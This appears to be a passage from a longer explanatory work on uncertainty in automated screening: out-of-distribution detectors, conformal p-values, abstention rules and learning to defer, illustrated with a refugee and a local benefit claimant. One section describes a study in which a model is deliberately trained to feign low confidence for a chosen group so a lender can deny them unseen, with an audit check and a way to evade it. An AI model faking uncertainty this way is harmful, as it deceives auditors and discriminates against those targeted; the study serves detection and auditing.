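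The simplest measure is the *highest class probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). If *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *c*, then

confidence = max<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*).

Research has found that neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so low confidence can serve as a warning. The model's confidence about the man is 55%, the higher of its probabilities for "fraud" (55%) and "honest" (45%). Its confidence is 99.6% for the refugee but never exceeds about 95% for past claimants, so by this measure she is more familiar than anyone in the training data.

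The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a record is from the average record, allowing for how much each field varies and how the fields vary together:

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* is the record, *μ* is the average and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which holds those variations. With two fields, this becomes

*d* = √((*u*² − 2*ruv* + *v*²) / (1 − *r*²)),

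where *u* and *v* are the person's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the fields. Suppose past claimants average one address change and one missing record, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5. The refugee is 4 and 10 standard deviations above average, so her distance is 10.1. The man's is 2.3. For neural networks, Li and colleagues explain, the usual version compares features that the network has computed from the input, and takes the distance to the nearest class.

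A third approach trains several models and measures how much they disagree. If *K* models give fraud probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*K*</sub>, with average *p̄*, one measure is the standard deviation:

*σ* = √((1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*p*<sub>*k*</sub> − *p̄*)²).

Three differently shaped formulas fitted past claimants equally well but gave the refugee 99.6%, 67% and 5%, a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. All three give the man 55%. But disagreement only helps detect unfamiliar people if the models differ in the right way. Suppose the agency instead refits the straight-line formula to different samples of past claimants, and the two weights come out at 0.8 and 0.4 in one version and 1.0 and 0.6 in another. Together with the original, these give the refugee 98.5%, 99.6% and 99.9%, and the man 45%, 55% and 65%, so they disagree more about him than about her.

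A *conformal p-value* turns any of these measures into a rank among held-out people, whose records the agency kept out of training. *ConfHit* (2026) sets out the standard formula. For a score that is larger for stranger people, it becomes

*p* = (1 + number of held-out people at least as strange) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of held-out people. Suppose there are 999, and none is as far from the average as the refugee. Her p-value is then 0.001. If 69 are at least as far away as the man, his is 0.07. An agency that marks people as unfamiliar when *p* is 0.01 or less will, on average, wrongly mark at most 1% of the population it sampled. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that such values can also limit the expected share of familiar people among everyone marked.

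But the rank is only as reliable as the measure used to produce it. If the agency ranks people by how unsure the AI system is about them, all 999 held-out claimants look stranger than the refugee, and her p-value is 1.

| | Local man | Refugee |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 55% | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Disagreement, three differently shaped formulas | 0 points | 39 points |
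| Disagreement, three straight-line formulas | 8 points | 0.6 points |
| Conformal p-value, based on distance | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The model's confidence doesn't show that the refugee is unfamiliar, because it depends on how far a case is from the boundary where the model gives each of the two answers 50%. Her case is far from that boundary, and each additional missing record moves it further away and makes the model more confident. Each missing record also moves her case further from those of past claimants, which is the distance that the distance measure tracks.

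### Two kinds of uncertainty

The model's predictions about these two people are uncertain for different reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from too little data. If the agency learned the outcomes for a few hundred resettled families, it could tell which of the three formulas was right about the refugee. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains no matter how many cases the agency collects. If 55% of people with the man's record commit fraud, the agency could confirm that rate with a million more such records and still not know whether he is one of them.

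A common way to separate the two uses *entropy*, which is 0 bits when a model is certain and 1 bit when it gives both answers 50%:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models, and the epistemic part is the remainder, called *mutual information*. With the three differently shaped formulas, the total is almost the same for both people, at 0.99 bits for the man and 0.98 bits for the refugee. All of the man's uncertainty is aleatoric, while the refugee's is 0.41 bits aleatoric and 0.57 bits epistemic.

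Real models don't separate disagreement from aleatoric uncertainty so neatly. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the images were house numbers. Disagreement rose along with aleatoric uncertainty and was not systematically higher for the house numbers. They also show that disagreement has a maximum that depends on the number of models. For a yes-or-no question, it can never exceed one bit. A refugee with 80 missing records might therefore cause no more disagreement than one with eight, although her distance would be nearly 13 times as large.

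### Tests on records about people

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested these ideas on data from intensive care patients. Its models used the first 48 hours of measurements to predict who would die in hospital. The researchers then multiplied one randomly chosen field by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might, and checked whether the models became less certain.

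Most methods became *more* certain as the values grew more absurd. The exceptions were two methods that model the records themselves and two that combine very different versions of a network. One of the last two also predicted deaths poorly, so its versions may have disagreed because none of them had learned the task well.

Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of training, by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission. Newborns were the only group that any method detected reliably. When emergency admissions were left out, detection was barely better than guessing. The models were also markedly worse at predicting which of these patients would die, so a hospital would have received confident but poor predictions with no warning.

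*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on newer data. The table shows results from one database of American hospitals. Each figure is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%. The first two columns use a standard neural network.

| Unfamiliar patients | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | Best result of any method |
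|---|---|---|---|
| One field multiplied by 10 | 41% | 69% | 84% |
| One field multiplied by 1,000 | 14% | 89% | 92% |
| Patients from another database | 51% | 84% | 100% |
| Other ethnic groups, after training on white patients | 47% | 57% | 61% |
| Younger patients, after training on over-70s | 46% | 52% | 52% |

The Mahalanobis distance is clearly better at catching extreme values, but no method is much good at recognizing an ethnic or age group that was absent from training. Missing such a group may not matter if its records overlap with everyone else's and mean the same thing, because the predictions could still be sound, but the emergency admissions show that this isn't a safe assumption. Results also depend on the type of network. With a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the highest class probability reached 71% on fields multiplied by 1,000.

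Many benchmarks also make detectors look better than they are. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CCD* that randomly splitting a table puts records from the same person in both the training and test data, so a detector rarely has to deal with an ordinary record from somebody new. When they tested eight detectors on new people or later periods instead, using six tables, the scores of all eight fell by 5 to 16 percentage points.

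One benchmark has 14 tables in which every test record comes from a new source, such as a new person, a new course or a later period. The detector must accept ordinary records and reject those of a kind that the model has never seen. A detector based on the model's highest class probability averaged 57%, and one based on distance to the nearest known records averaged 74%. The benchmark's creators reached 82% with their own method, which combines confidence with three distances.

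### Do these methods answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores on such tests won't solve the problem, because neither confidence nor distance shows whether an input comes from a different population. Confidence measures uncertainty among the model's possible answers, and distance measures how unusual the input's features are.

A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance, at 54%. Models also had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects, and high confidence on many unfamiliar ones. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

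Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies. Disagreement among models is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar, because it shrinks as the training data grows even though unfamiliar inputs remain. An extra "none of these" answer helps only if developers can supply good examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It classified bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters and mice.

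Other researchers still defend using disagreement. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty the "premier method" because it directly measures a model's knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges the critique but finds that mutual information separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the two other measures of epistemic uncertainty it compares. It adds that this may depend on the kind of shift. These results show that disagreement is often useful, even if it measures something else, as Li and colleagues claim.

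Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that scored 33% on scanned documents, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, which the training data also contained. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the models, the score rose to 91%. But his corrected tests also support part of the critique. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar documents separated them from familiar ones almost perfectly, while detectors without those examples did worse.

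Aldomà and colleagues accept much of the critique and propose to measure a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the training population at all. A system would estimate how common a record is, *p*(*x*), and combine this with its prediction:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the answer. They concede that *p*(*x*) is very hard to estimate for complex data such as images. Li and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, which is that a record can be rare in the training population without being more common in any other. In one of their tests, models that described familiar images *better* were worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

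For a benefit office, the objection is less serious than it sounds. The office needs to know whether the fraud model was trained on enough records like the refugee's to justify a score of 99.6%, not which population she comes from. A distance of 10.1 is a good reason to think it wasn't. Distance is also much easier to measure for a record with a dozen fields than for a photograph. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, though, an agency may be better off with a model that scores newcomers correctly than with one that merely detects them, and some detection methods make correct scoring harder. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images, it became over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones.

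### What the fields don't record

Suppose a fraud model treats regular payments from many people into one account as a sign of undeclared income. In some migrant communities, the members of a savings club all pay into one person's account. The account holder's bank record may look exactly like that of a local trader who hides his earnings. Her record is close to the training data, the models give her similar scores, and her p-value is unremarkable. She is unfamiliar only because the payments mean something different in her case.

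Lu and Ishwaran (2026) acknowledge in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* that no detector that looks only at the recorded fields can find such a difference. Their own detector compares people only on the fields that matter for the prediction, so an irrelevant oddity doesn't make someone look unfamiliar. This is a sensible improvement, but it can't reveal the savings club. The agency would need either a new field, such as the reason for the payments, or verified outcomes for people like her.

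### When a whole minority looks unfamiliar

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and mark nearly everyone in a small group. Conformal p-values don't prevent this, because their guarantee covers only the population as a whole. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to a minority, and aims to mark the strangest 1%. It could mark 0.2% of the majority (196 people) and 40% of the minority (800 people) and still meet its target.

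The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who studied tables grouped by categories such as person or course, but not by ethnicity. Thirteen of the 14 detectors they examined rated ordinary records from new sources as more unusual than ordinary records from familiar ones. In a table of hand gestures, new people appeared more unusual than a new gesture, judging by a model's confidence. Its median confidence was 98% for known gestures by familiar people, 76% for a gesture it had not been trained on, and 51% for known gestures by new people.

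One method is to hide each set of groups from the model in turn and record how unfamiliar ordinary members of that set then appear. The detector compares newcomers with those results. A benefit office could do this with nationalities or regions of origin, if it holds that information. But the method assumes that the next group to arrive will resemble the hidden ones, and people fleeing a new war may not.

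Comparing members of a minority only with each other would even out the rates at which groups are marked as unfamiliar, but it requires enough members. With 20 held-out people, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 5%, so nobody could meet a 1% threshold. The comparison could also hide a real gap in the model's training data. The refugee may be ordinary among refugees, but a fraud model trained on local claimants still has no basis for her score. When a detector marks a whole minority, the training data may in fact include too little about them, and the agency should then doubt the model.

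### Why the two scores must stay separate

If an agency adds unfamiliarity to the threat score to prioritize unusual cases, it can flag people because it lacks data about people like them. Suppose it flags totals above 60% and adds up to 40 percentage points for unfamiliarity. A local claimant with a threat score of 30% and average unfamiliarity gets 50% and passes. A newcomer with the same threat score gets close to 70%, and the agency flags her.

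Unfamiliarity is evidence of a threat only if real threats are more likely than innocent people to be unfamiliar. In the earlier screening example, the unfamiliar group had the same base rate as everyone else, so being in it was not evidence of a threat. Adding an unfamiliarity score to the threat score would also count some facts twice. The refugee's missing records have already raised her fraud score, and they would raise the combined score again by making her unusual.

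Anomaly detectors that treat rarity as risk rely on fraudsters being more unusual than honest people, which may sometimes be true. Benchmarks for these tools can build in the same assumption. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), for example, uses tables whose descriptions mark some rows as "fraud", "failure" or "defect" and treats those rows as the anomalies to find. An agency that believes unusual claimants cheat more often should check a random sample of them and a random sample of other claimants, then compare the rates of cheating.

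Keeping the scores separate also helps with people whose threat scores are low. If a model trained on local arrests gives a newly arrived delivery driver a score of 2%, her unfamiliarity is no reason for the police to raise it, but it does mean that the 2% is as poorly supported as the refugee's 99.6%.

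## Abstaining from a judgement

A system that has little evidence about a person can decline to judge them. Computer scientists call this *selective classification*, or classification with a *reject option*. The standard rule is to abstain when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from abstaining. This rule depends entirely on the system's probability estimates, so it does not protect people for whom those estimates are badly wrong.

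### When abstaining is cheaper than a mistake

C. K. Chow, who had earlier worked on character recognition, published the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose it costs *F* to flag an innocent person, *M* to miss a real threat and *A* to abstain. If *p* is the probability that someone is a threat, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* for flagging them, *pM* for clearing them and *A* for abstaining. The system should choose the cheapest option:

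- Flagging costs less than abstaining if (1 − *p*)*F* < *A*, so the system flags when *p* > 1 − *A*/*F*.
- Clearing costs less than abstaining if *pM* < *A*, so it clears when *p* < *A*/*M*.
- Between these limits, it abstains.

With *F* = 10, *M* = 20 and *A* = 1, the limits are 90% and 5%. The local man with a 55% fraud score falls between them. Flagging him has an expected loss of 4.5 and clearing him 11, both much higher than the loss of 1 from abstaining. The gap between the limits narrows as *A* rises. At *A* = 4 the limits are 60% and 20%, and at about 6.7 they meet at 33%, so the system never has a reason to abstain.

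Some agencies can't assign a numerical loss to abstention, but they can instead fix the share of cases the system must judge or the error rate they will tolerate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy under all three approaches is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available judgement is above some limit.

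The rule flags the resettled refugee, whose score is 99.6%. It calculates an expected loss of only 0.04 for flagging her, but if her true probability of fraud is 5%, the expected loss is 9.5. Lowering *A*, the loss assigned to abstaining, would hardly help, because the system would abstain on her only if *A* were below about 0.04, and at that level it would abstain on almost everyone.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But small errors often do no harm, because the rule depends only on which side of a limit a probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. It makes no difference, for example, whether someone's probability is 92% or 97%. The error in the refugee's probability is far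 larger. The three formulas that fitted past claimants equally well give her 99.6%, which means a flag; 67%, which means abstention; and 5%, which is low enough to clear her at no extra cost.

The system needs a different reason to abstain on the refugee. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes between *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the model can't recover the right answer from the data, and *novelty rejection*, for cases too unlike the training data. A separate filter can check for novelty before the threat model scores the record. A filter based on the distance measure described earlier would stop the refugee's record and let the local man's through. Chow's rule would then abstain on him because his case is ambiguous.

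### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020; presented at ICLR 2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues were the first to show that abstention can make a model more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. They used five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue, and grouped the examples in each by the right answer and the clue. They then made the models abstain increasingly often, starting with their least confident predictions.

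| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Chest drain or other device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
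| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In the X-ray data, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, who, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the research, have not yet been treated. Missing documents could similarly cause a fraud model to misclassify refugees.

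Jones and colleagues explain the results using the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. If the system abstains whenever confidence is below *τ*, only margins of at least *τ* or at most −*τ* remain. Accuracy among the people it still judges is

accuracy = *R*(*τ*) / (*R*(*τ*) + *W*(*τ*)),

where *R*(*τ*) is the share of people it judges correctly with confidence of at least *τ*, and *W*(*τ*) is the share it judges wrongly with that much confidence. They proved that if a group's margins follow a bell curve, or any of a broad family of symmetric curves, abstaining more raises accuracy when it starts at 50% or more and lowers it when it starts below 50%.

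Suppose 10% of the people screened belong to an unfamiliar group. Margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.25 for this group and on 1 for everyone else. The numbers are invented, but the confidence scale is the one Jones and colleagues used.

| Minimum confidence | Accuracy overall | Accuracy for familiar people | Accuracy for unfamiliar people | Share of unfamiliar people judged |
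|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (never abstains) | 80% | 84% | 40% | 100% |
| 88% | 91% | 96% | 32% | 33% |
| 98% | 97% | 99% | 23% | 5% |

An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would see a large improvement. The unfamiliar group benefits in one way, since wrong judgements fall from about 599 per 1,000 members to 40. But the judgements the system still makes about the group are more likely to be wrong, and it makes them with very high confidence.

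In screening, the group to watch is innocent newcomers. The system is wrong about every one it flags, so its accuracy on them is below 50% if it flags more than half. Error rates this high can occur in practice. Cognitec's age-estimation algorithm, for example, classed more than half of the West African 16-year-olds in NIST's data as adults. If its age estimates for these children followed a bell curve, abstaining on estimates close to 18 would make it wrong about an even larger share of those it still judged. A challenge age avoids this problem because the system then withholds only the judgement "adult".

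*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a more general condition, which also covers margins that don't follow these curves. Accuracy rises steadily as the system abstains more if, and only if, the system is no more accurate on any band of less confident cases than on all the cases above it combined. In the example, the system judges 44% of unfamiliar people correctly when its confidence is between 50% and 88%, but only 32% when its confidence is higher, so the condition fails. An agency that knows enough outcomes could test this condition for each group before it lets a system abstain.

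Abstention can also go wrong by falling mostly on minorities. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted US census records into cells of people with identical details. They found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Models tend to be less confident about small cells, so a system with a confidence threshold will abstain on them most. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also describes abstention as "far from a neutral fix". But abstention doesn't always fall unevenly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models on data from pupils learning mathematics, and each abstained on 19–22% of cases whatever the pupil's gender. Rates differed more by age, probably because older pupils had harder questions.

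### Remedies for unequal abstention

Jones and colleagues got better results when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the error on the group with the highest error. Accuracy then rose for all groups as the model abstained more. The method requires developers to know which groups matter and to label every training record with its group.

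Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proposed a criterion called *sufficiency*. It requires the same score to mean the same probability in every group:

P(threat | score, group *a*) = P(threat | score, group *b*).

Bu and colleagues proved that if scores are calibrated within each group, abstaining on the least confident cases never lowers any group's accuracy or precision. A confidence of 60% then means a 40% chance of error in every group, so the system always drops the judgements most likely to be wrong. The screening example at the start didn't meet this condition, since a flag meant a 10% chance of a threat for most people and a 0.9% chance for the unfamiliar group.

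During training, the method fits a separate predictor for each group on shared features. It penalizes the model whenever the predictor for a person's own group does better than one for a randomly chosen group, since the same features then still mean different things for different groups. The tests also compared the method with group DRO. The table shows the gap in precision between two groups, in percentage points, averaged over all levels of coverage.

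| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 22.0 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| CivilComments | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CheXpert-device | 6.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

The Adult test is the most relevant to unfamiliar people, because Bu and colleagues deleted all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Sufficiency almost closed the gap there, but average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 88.7%. Group DRO widened the gap on the X-rays, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Training for sufficiency, however, requires reliable outcomes for each group, and selective labels can make those hard to get.

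Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model to meet chosen limits on disparities and abstention rates, using records with unknown outcomes. That would suit an agency with few verified cases, but the adjusted model's accuracy still depends on the original scores. Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, designed a method that abstains within each group almost as rarely as the best rule for that group would, even when groups overlap. They have tested it only on synthetic data.

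O'Neill and Costello's classifier abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers. For example, if 50 of 100 people with identical details have committed fraud, both "fraud" and "honest" would be wrong for half of them. When only a few people share the same details, it classifies them by the larger group they belong to, so it abstains less often on minorities. This is risky for newcomers, because the same details may mean something else for most people in the larger group.

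### Prediction sets and their guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. A fraud system with a target of 90% would work like this:

1. The agency sets aside some *calibration cases* with known outcomes that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each case, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the true answer from 1. A high result means that the truth surprised the model.
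3. It sorts the results and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. This value is the cutoff.
4. For a new person, the set includes every answer whose result is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.6, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 40%. The system abstains on the local man because his set contains both "fraud" and "honest", but it flags the refugee because her set contains only "fraud".

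The set can also be empty. With two answers and this way of scoring them, that happens only if neither answer is likely enough, since their probabilities add up to 100%. The local man's set is empty with a cutoff of 0.3, but the refugee's would not be empty at any sensible cutoff. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) treats an empty set as a sign of an atypical or out-of-distribution case, which is misleading in this setting.

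The guarantee holds on average across the population that supplied the calibration cases. Researchers call the share of sets that include the right answer "coverage", but *inclusion rate* avoids confusion with the share of cases a system judges. An inclusion rate of 90% doesn't mean 90% of flags are right. If one person in 1,000 is a threat, a system that always answered "innocent" would have an inclusion rate of 99.9% without identifying any threats.

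As with conformal p-values, the average can hide a low inclusion rate in a small group. A group that makes up 2% of the population could have an inclusion rate of only 20% without breaking the guarantee. If the calibration cases don't include the group at all, even the average is no longer guaranteed once its members start to arrive. Casacuberta and Kanade give a guarantee for each group, but it is weaker for smaller groups. With an error allowance of 1%, the guaranteed inclusion rate is at least 50% for a group that makes up 2% of the population, but there is no guarantee for a group that makes up 1%.

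### Calibrating on a small group

An agency can restore the guarantee for a group by calculating a separate cutoff from that group's calibration cases. It needs at least nine cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. With only eight cases and a 90% target, the formula in step 3 requires a ninth result, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set contains both answers and the system abstains on everyone in the group.

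The cutoff can still be unreliable when the minimum is met, because the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the agency might have drawn, not for the single sample it has. With 20 cases and a 90% target, there is about a one in 20 chance that the group's true inclusion rate will be below 78%. With 1,000 cases, there is about the same chance that it will be below 88%.

Setting separate cutoffs for threats and innocent people within the group requires even more data. If one member in 1,000 is a threat, the agency would have to establish the outcomes of about 9,000 members to expect to find nine threats.

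To limit wrong flags, however, the system needs only the cutoff for innocent members. It flags a person only if "innocent" is missing from the set, and the cutoff limits how often that happens to innocent people. In the earlier example, a random check of 100 claims from an unfamiliar group would find about 98 honest ones, enough to hold the group's expected false positive rate to about 1%. If some honest refugees also had scores near 99.6%, the cutoff would rise to allow for them, and the system would stop flagging people like her. But it would also abstain on, or clear, more of the group's fraudsters.

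### A benchmark on fraud and other rare events

Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets in which one answer is much rarer than the other. The datasets include credit defaults, truck failures and 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The researchers made 3,150 runs, using seven kinds of model, three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random splits of the data. The target inclusion rate was 90%.

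| Method | Inclusion rate for the rare answer | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all cases | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Separate cutoff for each answer | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separate cutoffs, adjusted for costs | 97.7% | 71.9% |

When the rare answer was correct, sets made with a single cutoff included it less than a third of the time, and under 1% of the time for truck failures with some models. Separate cutoffs fixed this but tripled the abstention rate. The British model for benefit advances scored about a million people in a year, so an abstention rate of 38% would leave about 380,000 without a judgement.

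The reduction in penalties is less certain. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed case and 0.5 for a human review, Singh and colleagues report an average penalty of 0.313 per case with abstention and 0.510 with the best rule that never abstains. But their summary of all the runs gives 0.340 for that second rule, although the penalty for a review shouldn't affect a rule that never uses one. If 0.340 is correct, abstention reduces the average penalty by about 8% instead of 39%.

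The benchmark covers rare answers, such as fraud, and has no results for rare groups of people. Improving the inclusion rate for fraud does little for innocent newcomers, and it could make the system abstain on more of them because more sets would include "fraud". Singh and colleagues leave fairness between groups to future work. They also warn that a cutoff based on fewer than 30 to 50 rare cases is unstable, and an agency may have fewer than that for a small community.

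### People left without a decision

An agency underestimates the harm of abstaining if it counts only the harm to itself. A claimant waiting for a decision may have no money for food, and a traveller may miss a flight. These delays hurt honest people most, so the penalty a decision rule assigns to abstaining should depend on whether the person is innocent. Casacuberta and Kanade's version of Chow's rule allows this.

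Suppose abstaining still costs 1 if the person is a fraudster, but 6 if they are honest. With the other costs unchanged, the system should clear people who score below 24% instead of 5%, and flag those above 80% instead of 90%. The typical claimant in the earlier fraud example scored 17%, so the new limits would clear them at once instead of leaving them waiting for a decision. The new limits also flag people between 80% and 90%, which is reasonable only if those scores are well calibrated.

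The harm caused by abstaining also depends on whether the agency pays a claimant provisionally or withholds everything until somebody reviews the case.

### Institutions that pretend to be uncertain

An institution can also use abstention to turn people away without formally refusing them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid some applicants, so it labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a review so demanding that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, so the lender is less likely to face a discrimination charge.

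The researchers built such a model to show that it is feasible. They trained it normally on most people, but for a chosen group they rewarded it for giving the right answer with low confidence. In a test on loan data, this group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Training pushed the model's confidence in the right answer towards 60% for this group, while its accuracy stayed at about 94%. Auditing its accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem, and the lender could still tell which of these applicants would repay.

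The manipulation does show up in calibration, because people the model scores at about 60% confidence turn out as predicted far more often than that. The lender may not want to reveal its model to an auditor, so Rabanser and colleagues designed a check based on *zero-knowledge proofs*. These let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it:

1. The lender commits to a model cryptographically, so that it can't substitute another one during the audit.
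2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that each score came from the committed model.
4. The protocol groups the scores by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. It reveals only whether every gap is below a public limit.

The loan model took 0.42 seconds per case, so checking 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. A model that estimated age from photographs took 333 seconds per case, so checking the same number would take more than five weeks.

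The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. Removing such people from the reference data made the manipulation much harder to detect. Auditors may struggle to protect unfamiliar people because verified cases of them are likely to be scarce. A failed check also doesn't prove bad faith. A model trained without data on refugees might give them 55% without any manipulation, and it would look as badly calibrated as a manipulated model if nearly all of them turned out to be honest.

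A dishonest institution could also evade the check by adding a separate novelty filter and setting it to withhold decisions from the people the institution wants to avoid. The model's confidence scores would stay calibrated. To catch this, an auditor would have to examine the filter too, and compare how often each group gets no decision and how long its members wait for one.

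## Deferring to human reviewers

When a system abstains, a human reviewer usually decides. The simplest arrangement sends reviewers every case the model is unsure about, which assumes they are equally good at all of them. *Learning to defer* instead trains a model to predict both the right answer and whether a human would do better. The training uses records of past human decisions, which provide little evidence of how well reviewers would judge a person unlike anyone they have judged before. Sending that person's case to a reviewer also helps only if the reviewer can correct the model's mistakes, and experimental results differ on how often reviewers do.

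### Predicting when a human would do better

Ordinary abstention has a fixed cost, whoever the case concerns. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this cost with the loss from the human's own mistakes. Their system minimizes

*L* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [(1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) ℓ(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>i</sub>*) + *s<sub>i</sub>* ℓ(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>i</sub>*)],

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the right answer for person *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's answer, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human's answer and ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer. The system sets *s<sub>i</sub>* to 1 if it defers and 0 if it judges. In words, it counts the human's loss for the people it passes on and the model's loss for everyone else, and tries to make the total as small as possible.

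A model should sometimes decide a case itself even when it is unsure, because the human reviewer may be less accurate. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the diagnosis.

They tested the idea on criminal records and health insurance data, using a second model to simulate the human. In one test, they gave the simulated human extra information but reversed 30% of its decisions about one group, such as younger defendants. The system learned to defer less often on that group and more often on the others. The best combinations of model and simulated human were more accurate than either alone.

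Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every mistake costs the same. The system should defer if

max<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(human is right | *x*),

where *x* is the person's record. The left side is the model's confidence in its likeliest answer. For the local man with a 55% fraud score, it is 55%. If reviewers are right about 80% of people like him, the system defers.

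To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of answers. Training always rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right answer, and also to "defer" whenever the human got the case right. For the local man, the ideal probabilities are 31% for "fraud" (0.55/1.8), 25% for "honest" (0.45/1.8) and 44% for "defer" (0.8/1.8). "Defer" has the highest probability, as the rule requires. They prove that minimizing their training loss leads to the best rule in general, which the earlier method didn't guarantee.

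Training both parts together lets the model concentrate on the people whom reviewers misjudge. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) warns that the model will then be at its worst on the cases it normally passes to reviewers, and that it may have to judge those cases anyway if half the reviewers are on holiday.

### Why the rule fails for the refugee

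The rule depends on two probabilities, and both can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar person. The model gives a 99.6% probability that the resettled refugee is a fraudster. Even if the agency somehow knew that its reviewers were right about 99% of people like her, the rule would leave her case with the model because 99% is lower than 99.6%.

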